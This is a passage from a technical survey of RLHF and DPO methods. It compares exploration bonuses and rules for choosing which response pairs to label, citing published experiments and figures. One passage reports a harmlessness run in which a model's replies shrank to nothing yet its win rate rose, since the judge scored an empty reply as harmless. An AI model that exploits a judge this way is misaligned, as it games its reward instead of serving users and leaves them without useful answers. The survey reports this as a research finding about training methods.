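As expected, SELM and XPO pull ahead only in later rounds. Their leads are small, however, and Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. VPO ends level with DPO.

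COPO's lead is largest in the first round, so better coverage cannot be the main explanation. The bonus may improve the update itself, or the training set-ups may differ. The DPO and SELM figures are identical to those published by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, so COPO was apparently compared with another group's runs.

COPO's test of $\alpha$ on Llama 3 is better evidence because it varies only the bonus. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 0.8 points in the first round, 1.1 in the second and 1.8 in the third. The gain grew each round, as it should if exploration helps. Raising $\alpha$ further to 0.5 lowered the final result by 0.7 points. At that value, the model collected new responses for two rounds and then stopped improving.

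Sampling more responses per prompt may work as well as adding an exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues compared XPO, which used two responses per prompt, with an existing model trained using plain DPO with eight responses sampled per prompt. The existing model scored higher on AlpacaEval (31.7% vs. 29.35%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1% vs. 27.2%). Sampling more responses is simpler, though XPO needed only a quarter as many.

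An exploration bonus also makes responses harder to rank accurately, because it favours the unusual ones that a reward model is most likely to score incorrectly. The reward model that ranked responses for COPO, SELM and VPO's Zephyr tests has only 0.4 billion parameters.

### The prompts do not change

COPO's policy chooses only responses, and its prompts all come from the roughly 60,000 in UltraFeedback. Its data therefore cannot cover the entire prompt-response space, although Bai and colleagues write that it ideally could with infinitely many rounds. The bonus averages over prompts already in the data, so changing $\alpha$ cannot add a question about a child's fever if the dataset has none. An unusual prompt may raise the pseudo-count bonus of every answer to it, but that part of the bonus is the same for each answer and cancels out when training adjusts their scores.

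The claim is doubtful even for responses to the existing prompts. Each round uses a different portion of the dataset, so over the whole experiment a prompt receives only one new response in addition to the two it came with. Counts for a single prompt never build up, and the network can estimate a response's novelty only by comparing it with responses to other prompts.

Bai and colleagues' guarantee averages over a fixed distribution of prompts, and they suggest a changing prompt set as future work in their conclusion. The guarantees of SELM, XPO and VPO have the same limit, so a developer who wants wider prompt coverage has to add prompts separately.

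### When sampling is enough

Kim and colleagues proved that on-policy DPO converges quickly without any bonus once each batch is large enough for the starting policy's coverage. This is compatible with the two-response example from Xie and colleagues because the results concern different stages. In that example, the optimal response is so rare that the developer is unlikely to sample it even once. Kim and colleagues point out that such examples show how many pairs are needed before learning can start, not how fast the error falls afterwards.

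Ordinary sampling is enough if the model writes the offer of a trainer 1% of the time, as in the earlier example. But if it does so only once in a million samples, 1,000 pairs have a 0.2% chance of containing the offer at all.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give another reason why a bonus may be unnecessary in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their algorithm fits a preference model to all the labels so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that model were exactly right. Each new pair has one response from this policy and one from the reference policy. Regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$, more slowly than the $\sqrt{T}$ proved for COPO, SELM and VPO. The result also holds for circular preferences, and in simulations the method did about as well as more elaborate methods that use optimistic estimates.

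The KL penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never gives a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so any response that the optimal policy produces often cannot be too rare under the reference policy. The regret bound includes this factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Weak penalties are therefore the difficult case for both Wu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. The need for a bonus depends on the size of β relative to the range of the rewards, so no single value of β marks the point at which a bonus becomes necessary.

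Unfortunately, a bonus is also hardest to use when β is small. XPO's guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of its loss, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as β shrinks. Before adding a bonus, a developer can sample a few hundred responses to some typical prompts and check whether any are good but unusual. If some are, larger batches or more candidates may be enough, and a small bonus is worth testing against a run with $\alpha$ set to zero. If none are, the bonus has almost nothing to amplify, and such responses are more likely to come from another model or from a prompt that asks for several different answers.

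## Choosing which pairs to label

A developer usually has far more pairs of responses than the labelling budget allows. Eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts make 280,000 possible pairs. A common rule is to label the pairs about which the model is most uncertain, but "uncertain" can mean two different things, and the most popular measure does not distinguish between them.

### Missing data and near-ties

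That measure is the reward margin, the absolute difference between the predicted rewards of the two responses:

$$m = |\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$$

At a margin of $m$, the model predicts that its favoured response wins with probability $\sigma(m)$, which is 50% when $m = 0$ and 95% when $m = 3$.

Suppose the margin between a friendly note and an offer to pay for a dog trainer is zero because the data contain no such offers. This uncertainty is epistemic, because a few labels might show that judges prefer the offer nine times out of ten. The margin is also zero for two equally friendly notes, one starting with "Hi" and the other with "Hello", but it will still be close to zero after a thousand labels because judges have no reason to prefer either. This is label ambiguity, the uncertainty that remains when judges disagree or the responses are equally good.

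Near-ties take many labels to settle, and it does little harm if the model gets them wrong. If 52% of judges prefer one response, it takes about 2,500 independent verdicts to put the observed share two standard errors from 50%. If 88% prefer it, a handful is enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two responses' rewards differ by only 0.08 in the first case, compared with 2 in the second.

Ambiguity also depends on the judge. When Muldrew and colleagues asked two models to judge the same 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. Coin flips would match half the time. So a pair can be worth the money to label with one judge but not with another.

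A large margin is no easier to interpret, since the model may have been trained on many similar pairs or may be extrapolating from very few. The earlier example of 99 politeness pairs and one threat pair shows how margins and uncertainty scores can conflict. We assume the model has learned a weight of 2 for politeness and −0.5 for threats, with β at 1.

| Candidate pair | Difference in politeness | Difference in threat | Margin | Uncertainty score |
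|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two friendly notes, one slightly warmer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Friendly against curt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Grovelling against rude | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Curt, with and without a threat | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The smallest-margin rule selects the first pair, and the largest-margin rule selects the third. Labeling either pair would teach the model nothing about threats. The uncertainty score selects the last pair.

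### Labelling the most confident predictions

Muldrew and colleagues choose the largest margins. Their full method, Active Preference Learning, first ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, estimated from eight samples $y^1,\dots,y^8$:

$$\mathcal{H}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8}\log \pi(y^n \mid x)$$

The entropy is high if the model spreads its probability over many different responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, one round works like this:

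1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and keep the 2,048 with the highest entropy.
2. Let the model write two responses to each.
3. Label the 128 pairs with the largest margins.

The idea is that the model is more likely to be wrong on high-entropy prompts, and that a confident mistake leads to a large correction. Muldrew and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters completed film reviews, aiming to make them positive, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table shows win rates averaged over nine runs, against the initial model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

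| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

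Margins cannot improve the first batch, because every implicit reward is zero before training, which makes ranking by margin arbitrary. In later batches, the margin rule beats random choice by 6 points on reviews, but the lead shrinks to 2 as labels accumulate. On summaries, the lead grows from 1 point to 4. Choosing by entropy alone gives nearly the same results as random choice. The standard errors range from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using margins alone, because adding entropy helped on only one task and requires extra sampling.

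### Does the gradient weight justify it?

Their argument rests on the weight in the DPO gradient, which is close to 1 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. When they checked the selected pairs, they did find many confident mistakes. However, the developer cannot tell the mistakes from the correct predictions until the labels arrive, and a correct prediction at a large margin has a weight close to zero. If the model is wrong on a share $q$ of the pairs with margin $m$, their average weight is

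$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-m) + q\,\sigma(m)$$

At a margin of 3, the two possible weights are 0.05 and 0.95. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, the average weight is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.41. At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.5 regardless of the verdict.

| Margin | Errors as frequent as the margin implies | Wrong 40% of the time | Wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
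| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

A large margin therefore raises the average weight only if the model is wrong more often than right. If the model is well calibrated, meaning its errors are as frequent as its margins imply, large-margin pairs are nearly useless by this measure.

Something else must explain the results, and there are at least three candidates. One is that the weight is only part of the gradient. It multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which is generally larger when the responses differ more. If that difference were twice as large in large-margin pairs, the average push would be 0.82 against 0.5, in favor of the margin rule.

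Requiring large margins may also exclude pairs of nearly identical responses. Small models that write short summaries probably often produce two that hardly differ, and such pairs waste labels. Training on them can also lower the probability of the preferred response, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues found with pairs of refusals.

Overconfidence is the third candidate. Pairs that differ in the same way push the same weights, so opposite labels partly cancel. If the labels split 60–40, the net push is 0.1 at a margin of zero and 0.35 at a margin of 3, where it reduces the model's confidence. These labels would lower the margin from 3 to about 0.4 without changing which response the model ranks higher, which is useful if the model has drifted too far towards one kind of response.

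### Labelling the closest calls

The opposite rule did better in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). Yang and colleagues started with a Llama-3-8B model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and a first round of DPO, using 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The model then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. They chose pairs by margin in two ways. In the first, they kept every prompt and picked one of its 28 possible pairs. In the second, they took one pair per prompt and picked which prompts to keep. A reward model served as the judge, and both it and GPT-4 scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

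Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins beat random choice in both versions, while choosing those with the largest margins did worse than random. After training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins, adding the remaining 5,000 lowered the win rate. Adding the 5,000 smallest-margin pairs to the 15,000 with the largest margins raised it sharply.

The model's accuracy before training helps test the argument about weights. The model ranked the largest-margin pairs correctly 61–63% of the time, so it made many confident mistakes. Its error rate on these pairs was close to the 40% used in the calculation above, yet choosing large-margin pairs still gave worse results. It ranked the smallest-margin pairs correctly 54–55% of the time, which is close to chance and consistent with both epistemic uncertainty and label ambiguity.

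Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds. In each, they took the smallest-margin pair for each of 10,000 prompts and labelled the half of those pairs with the smallest margins. The model improved every round, whereas with random selection it improved for a round or two and then got worse. They also varied how they split the labelling budget across rounds. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 13.5% when the budget shrank over the rounds, 13.1% when it stayed even and 12.1% when it grew. The even budget scored highest with the reward model, but the growing budget did worst by both measures.

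Yang and colleagues suggest that the two similar experiments favoured opposite rules because their models had different starting points. The models of Muldrew and colleagues had no preference training and learned from a few hundred labels, at a stage when large gradients may help most. The judge probably matters too. A reward model labels a near-tie the same way every time, so its labels can be informative about its own scoring even where human judges would split evenly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic judge may bias their findings and that they ignored how hard each pair is to label. People would take longer to label the closest pairs and do so less reliably, and leaving out both effects favours small margins.

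A developer can test part of this cheaply by labelling a few hundred random pairs and comparing the model's accuracy with its margins. Among 100 pairs with margins near 3, a calibrated model should make about five mistakes. If it does, labelling more of these pairs is pointless, but if it makes 40, the margins are a poor guide to its accuracy and neither rule has a firm basis.

### Letting the model supply its own labels

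Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, also send pairs with small margins to the judge, but they keep the confident pairs too. If a pair's margin is above a threshold, the model's own prediction becomes the label, known as a pseudo-label. (Their formula prints the inequality reversed, but the text and the label counts make the rule clear.) With the threshold at 1.5, the model labels a pair itself whenever it gives one response at least an 82% probability of being preferred.

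The theory behind the method uses a better measure, an uncertainty score. The algorithm selects a pair for labeling only when the pair's score exceeds a threshold, and it needs roughly $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels regardless of the total number of pairs, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between a best response and a worse one. For language models, Ji and colleagues replaced the uncertainty score with the margin, and they note that their theory does not cover this version.

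They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a dataset of 62,000 pairs. The table shows two of the six benchmarks and the average of all six.

| Training | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 57.29 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 |
| Threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.56 | 24.41 | 58.59 |
| Threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 |
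| Threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 | 58.80 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 58.66 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the method slightly beats ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would have achieved most of that reduction in labels. The method's 0.35-point lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and it is behind on average across the other five benchmarks. As the model labels more pairs itself, its TruthfulQA score rises and its mathematics gets worse, until at a threshold of 1.0 it solves fewer GSM8K problems than before training.

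Selecting which pairs to label did not account for the improvement. When Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs instead of pseudo-labeling them, the average score was at most 58.50 even with 43,000 labels, which is no better than ordinary DPO with fewer labels.

Using pseudo-labels also leads to more pseudo-labels. Training on its own predictions makes the model more confident, so more pairs pass the threshold and fewer go to the judge. At a threshold of 1.0, adding pseudo-labels reduced the number of judge labels from 40,000 to 16,000. Each pseudo-label has a small weight, at most 0.18 at a threshold of 1.5, but it always reinforces the model's existing preference. Pseudo-labels would therefore worsen the confident mistakes that Muldrew and colleagues want to find and correct. A developer who uses this method should still send a random sample of the confident pairs to the judge.

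### Optimal design for DPO

Optimal design avoids much of the confusion because it starts from the data already collected. Kveton and colleagues combine the uncertainty score with the model's predictions. Their algorithm starts with a matrix $H = \gamma I$ and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the policy from the labels so far, and compute $\mu$, the predicted probability that the first response wins, for each candidate pair.
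2. Scale each pair's feature difference $z$ to $v = \beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}\,z$.
3. Label the pair with the largest $v^\top H^{-1} v$.
4. Add $vv^\top$ to $H$.

To save time, they re-estimate the policy only when the number of labels doubles, and score 256 random candidates at each step. A small margin still raises a pair's score, through $\mu(1-\mu)$, but only in proportion to how much could be learned from the pair. With the earlier matrix $V$ in place of $H$, the threat pair in the table of candidate notes scores 0.12 and every other pair scores below 0.002. The pair of friendly notes scores lowest, despite having the smallest margin.

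Large-margin pairs may be worth labelling because their responses differ more, but to be as informative as a pair with a margin of zero, a pair with a margin of 3 needs a feature difference about 2.4 times as long.

Under the guarantee, the largest error in the predicted log-odds shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ labels. This requires a diverse pool because the algorithm can label each pair only once. Formally, there must be a constant $\kappa$ such that no pair in the pool, labelled or not, scores more than $\kappa$ times as high as the highest-scoring unlabelled pair. Suppose the pool contains a single threat pair. Once it has a label, its squared uncertainty score is 0.5, but the best remaining pair, friendly against curt, scores only 0.01. So $\kappa$ is at least 50, and the bound on the error is about seven times looser than with $\kappa = 1$. Kveton and colleagues have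 no general upper limit for $\kappa$. If several judges can give independent verdicts on the same pair, $\kappa$ is 1 and the bound is not loosened. Otherwise the developer needs more prompts and responses that produce threats.

In simulations with 65,536 pairs, the algorithm's largest error never exceeded that of random choice, the largest-margin rule or a design without the factor $\mu(1-\mu)$. A second version chooses pairs using all the verdicts, so it saves training time but not labels. It needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match what random choice achieved with 32,768.

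The tests on language models used 5,000 prompts from the Nectar dataset, with Llama-3.2 and Phi-3. The version with access to the labels when choosing pairs had clearly the lowest loss, and the version that must request labels was among the best three of five methods on loss at larger sample sizes. The methods had no clear order on accuracy. Kveton and colleagues think this is because many of the responses were of similar quality, so small changes in the model could reverse their ranking, which would limit what any choice of pairs could achieve.

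Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs care only about how wide the uncertainty is and ignore where it lies. Suppose the estimated reward difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the whole interval is above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. For the second pair, the sign is still open. They therefore divide the uncertainty by the margin, and spread labels over the pairs in proportions $\lambda$ that make the worst ratio as small as possible:

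$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}$$

With the earlier uncertainty scores for the notes, the ratio is 1.4 for the threat pair and 0.05 for each of the other three pairs. Those three share a ratio because they differ in the same direction, and any label that settles one also settles the others. The slightly warmer note therefore gets no special attention, though it would if the developer looked only at margins.

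The pairs that need the most labels are near-ties in which two features almost cancel, such as a polite but tedious note against a brisk but clear one. The number of labels grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the labels needed. Zhao and Jun have to assume that exact ties do not occur. They aim to rank every pair correctly because, they argue, a reward model should distinguish second best from third best, and they report better reward models than earlier designs produced with the same number of labels. This goal seems too strict for training a policy, since choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal notes does almost no harm.

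### Using the model's own gradients

Optimal design needs features, and fixed ones may leave out what matters. ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the feature difference with the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards:

$$s = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla\hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla\hat r(x,y_2)$$

Here $g$ describes how training on the pair would change the model's weights, and $V$ sums the outer products of $g$ for the pairs already chosen. A pair gets a high score if it would move the model in a direction that earlier pairs have not. The score does not depend on the margin, so a pair of equally good responses can score highly at first. After the developer has labelled a few such pairs, $V$ lowers the scores of similar pairs, whatever the labels were.

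The full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added weights, then use random projection to compress it to 8,192 numbers. They saw no further gain from using more. They also scale gradients to the same norm, because otherwise a response's length would affect its score. The method still needs a forward and a backward pass through the model for every candidate, whereas the margin rule needs only forward passes and random choice needs no passes at all.

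In each round of the main experiments, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the method chose 50 of them to label. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final responses. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. ActiveDPO generally earned the highest rewards, though in one Llama-2 test the methods' rewards were nearly equal by the last round.

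The largest-margin rule did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama-2, where it started strongly and then fell behind. Lin and colleagues suggest that large margins are often wrong early on, before the model has learned much, and mostly correct later. This would help reconcile the results of Muldrew and colleagues with those of Yang and colleagues. But their suggestion can't explain a lead in the first round, when all implicit rewards are equal, and it doesn't explain why the results with Gemma differed.

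The proof that the score bounds the error in predicted rewards also applies only to very wide, fully connected networks, and does not yet extend to transformers, the type of network used in language models. A separate experiment supports the decision to use the model's own gradients. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the best win rate for one version produced the worst for the other, so using the same ranking of pairs for every model would have been a poor choice for one of them.

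### Choosing after the verdict

If a reward model is the judge, labels cost little and the developer can look for confident mistakes directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, score each pair after the judge has ranked it:

$$\mathrm{PFP} = \log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi(y_w \mid x)$$

DOTA scores each pair by its preference perplexity, which is high if the model is more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. To save the computation of generating responses for every prompt, DOTA groups the prompts into clusters, samples a few prompts from one cluster at a time, and uses the average score of the resulting pairs to decide where to sample next.

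With Llama-3-8B and 30% of the prompts per round, DOTA averaged 42.8 on nine benchmarks. Random prompts averaged 39.3, and the full set averaged 42.4 but used more than three times as much compute as DOTA. SeRA, which keeps the pairs that the model already ranks correctly by the widest margin, averaged only 39.6. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently thus seem to add very little, as the gradient weight would suggest.

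The derivation of the score is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the reference policy stays close to the current one, the DPO weight is always about one half, so the size of the gradient depends on the slope of the log-ratio in their formula. They treat a high log-ratio as a sign of a steep slope, but a function's value does not determine its slope. The score also sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so it depends on length. If each token has a probability of one half, a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 69 to the score. Some of the benefit might therefore come from selecting pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, although this would not obviously help on mathematics and code, where DOTA also beat random choice.

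### Filling a batch

All these scores rate one pair at a time, so a batch of the highest-scoring pairs can contain many near-duplicates, as happened with BALD. The practical algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) can have this problem because it computes the uncertainty scores once per batch and takes the highest. A margin rule does not prevent it either, and Muldrew and colleagues list diversity within the batch as future work.

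Suppose the notes have a third feature, whether the writer offers to pay for a trainer, and two labelled pairs differ in it. The diagonal of $V$ is then 100 for politeness, 2 for threats and 3 for offers. The pool has plenty of pairs of each kind, and the developer wants 50 labels.

| How the batch is chosen | Threat pairs | Offer pairs | Diagonal of $V$ afterwards | Highest remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
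| Scores computed once | 50 | 0 | 100, 52, 3 | 0.58 |
| Scores updated after each choice | 25 | 25 | 100, 27, 28 | 0.19 |

In the first row, all 50 pairs had the highest scores when the algorithm ranked them, but the model learned little from them after the first few. In the second row, each choice lowers the scores of similar pairs, and the two gaps shrink together. The developer can update these scores before receiving any verdicts because $V$ does not depend on which response wins. ActiveDPO updates its matrix in the same way after each of its 50 choices.

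This update also accounts for redundancy among pairs from the same prompt. Three responses form three pairs, and once two of those pairs are labelled, the score of the third falls. Yang and colleagues avoid this redundancy by taking one pair per prompt, although two prompts can still be nearly identical. BAL-PM, described earlier, reduces redundancy between prompts by penalising those close to prompts already labelled.

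Some repetition is useful because averaging several verdicts on similar pairs reduces the judge's noise. The second batch in the table still contains 25 threat pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much variety matters when choosing clusters. Their full method adds a bonus to each cluster's average score, and the bonus shrinks as the developer samples from that cluster. The table shows average benchmark scores for this method and three simpler ones.

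| Choice of prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.3 | 49.4 | 42.9 |
| Same number from every cluster | 39.7 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
| Always the highest-scoring cluster | 40.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Highest score plus bonus | 42.8 | 52.6 | 45.6 |

Always choosing pairs from the highest-scoring cluster achieved less than half of the full method's gain over random choice. Spreading the prompts evenly, ignoring the score, added at most 0.4 points. Variety helped mainly by keeping score-based selection from picking the same kind of pair repeatedly.

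## Does choosing pairs beat picking them at random?

The selection rules described so far have not consistently beaten random choice. The method of Muldrew and colleagues beat it by only a few points, and rules that won in one study often lost in another. Two larger comparisons from 2026 seem to conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active choice. Melikidze and colleagues found that their best rule nearly tripled the average gain from DPO, although a rule based purely on uncertainty did worse than random.

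### One active method in online DPO

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each model went through 625 steps of online DPO on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. In one arm, they labelled random pairs of the model's own responses. In the other, they chose pairs with the full method of Muldrew and colleagues, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest margins.

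The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs also scored the trained model against the model before training. To check general ability, Oh and colleagues measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs for some of the results.

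| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% ± 32.3 | 97.4% ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 | +1.18 ± 0.14 | +0.29 ± 0.84 |
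| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

Random choice had a higher average win rate than active choice in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Oh and colleagues describe the benefit of active choice as negligible, but active choice was harmful under their best judges, the GPT-5 models, where it lost all six comparisons by 3 to 19 points.

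High win rates sometimes came with serious damage to the model. When DeBERTa judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs reached a 97.9% win rate but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average response to 16 test prompts shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the win rate rose above 70% because an empty reply is harmless.

Active choice seemed to prevent such collapses for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, but the standard deviations suggest there is little evidence for this. Three runs would give a mean of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90 if two hardly changed and one lost 28 points. Random choice had average losses of more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations, and active choice had them in three. If each reflects a single failed run, random choice failed in 6 of 81 runs and active choice in 3 of 81, a difference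 that could easily be chance. In the fifth row of the table, the active method collapsed instead.

Active choice was also slower. One cycle of collecting data and updating the model took 8.95 seconds with random choice and 180.93 seconds with active choice, or 20.2 times as long, because the active method has to generate and score extra candidates. The extra time matters less when labels are expensive. At an assumed $3 per hour for the GPU, the additional 172 seconds cost 14 cents, probably less than one careful human judgment. Active choice also didn't produce a better model, which is a stronger objection than the time it took.

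Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and its second step selects the pairs about which the model is most confident. Their result is therefore weak evidence about optimal design or other methods that look for gaps in the data.

### Nine rules and thirty models

ActiveUltraFeedback, the system that Melikidze and colleagues built, starts with a much more varied set of responses. For each prompt, 30 models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters write one response each. An ensemble of 20 small networks, attached to a frozen reward model, predicts each response's reward. The average prediction is $r$, and the standard deviation $s$ serves as the epistemic uncertainty. The bounds on the reward are then

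$$\ell_j = r_j - c\,s_j, \qquad u_j = r_j + c\,s_j$$

where $c$ is 1 or 2. In the best case for response $j$, it beats response $k$ with probability $\sigma(u_j - \ell_k)$, and in the worst case with probability $\sigma(\ell_j - u_k)$. The system picks one pair for each prompt in a batch of 64, has a large language model judge it, and retrains the ensemble before the next batch.

Five of the nine rules use these bounds:

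- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest gap between the best-case and worst-case probabilities.
- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then repeats the draw until a different response comes out on top.
- **MaxMinLCB** picks the response with the best worst-case result against any opponent, then the opponent most likely to beat it.
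- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** takes the highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the highest best-case probability that one response beats the other.

Suppose the bounds for four notes to the neighbour are as follows.

| Note | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Offer of a dog trainer | 0.5 | 2.5 |
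| Curt | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Threat | −2.5 | −1.5 |

InfoMax chooses the friendly note and the offer, because the friendly note's chance of winning could be anywhere from 33% to 85%. DTS and MaxMinLCB choose the same pair, since only these two notes could be the best. DeltaUCB chooses the offer and the threat, whose rewards could differ by as much as 5. DRTS pairs the threat with the friendly note three quarters of the time and with the offer otherwise.

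The other four rules do not use the ensemble. Random choice draws two of the 30 responses. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. Like *Olmo 3*, DeltaQwen skips the judge and always prefers the response from the larger of two Qwen models (32 billion parameters against 0.6 billion).

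Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on it with DPO. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the table orders the rules by the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO columns show the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, and the same average without AlpacaEval 2. A perfect score on each benchmark is 1.

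| Rule | Score gap | DPO gain | DPO gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
| DTS | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |
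| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |

The selection rules whose pairs had the largest score gaps produced the best DPO models, while InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB all did worse than random choice. DTS and MaxMinLCB usually compared two excellent answers. InfoMax favoured answers from small, older models, because their quality varied too much for the ensemble to predict. For reward models, InfoMax scored slightly higher than random choice, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. On two other prompt sets it beat random choice by 0.021 and 0.031, but on a third it did worse by 0.054.

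More than half of the advantage over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without it, DRTS's lead shrinks from 0.081 to 0.047 and DeltaUCB's from 0.074 to 0.031. Most of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA.

The headline figures also seem a little high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Their reward model gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the single result for random choice. The headline figures were probably higher because the team had tuned each ensemble-based rule over a grid of settings and chosen the best by benchmark results, which favours lucky runs. But they also tuned InfoMax this way, so the tuning cannot explain why it did so much worse than DRTS.

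### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

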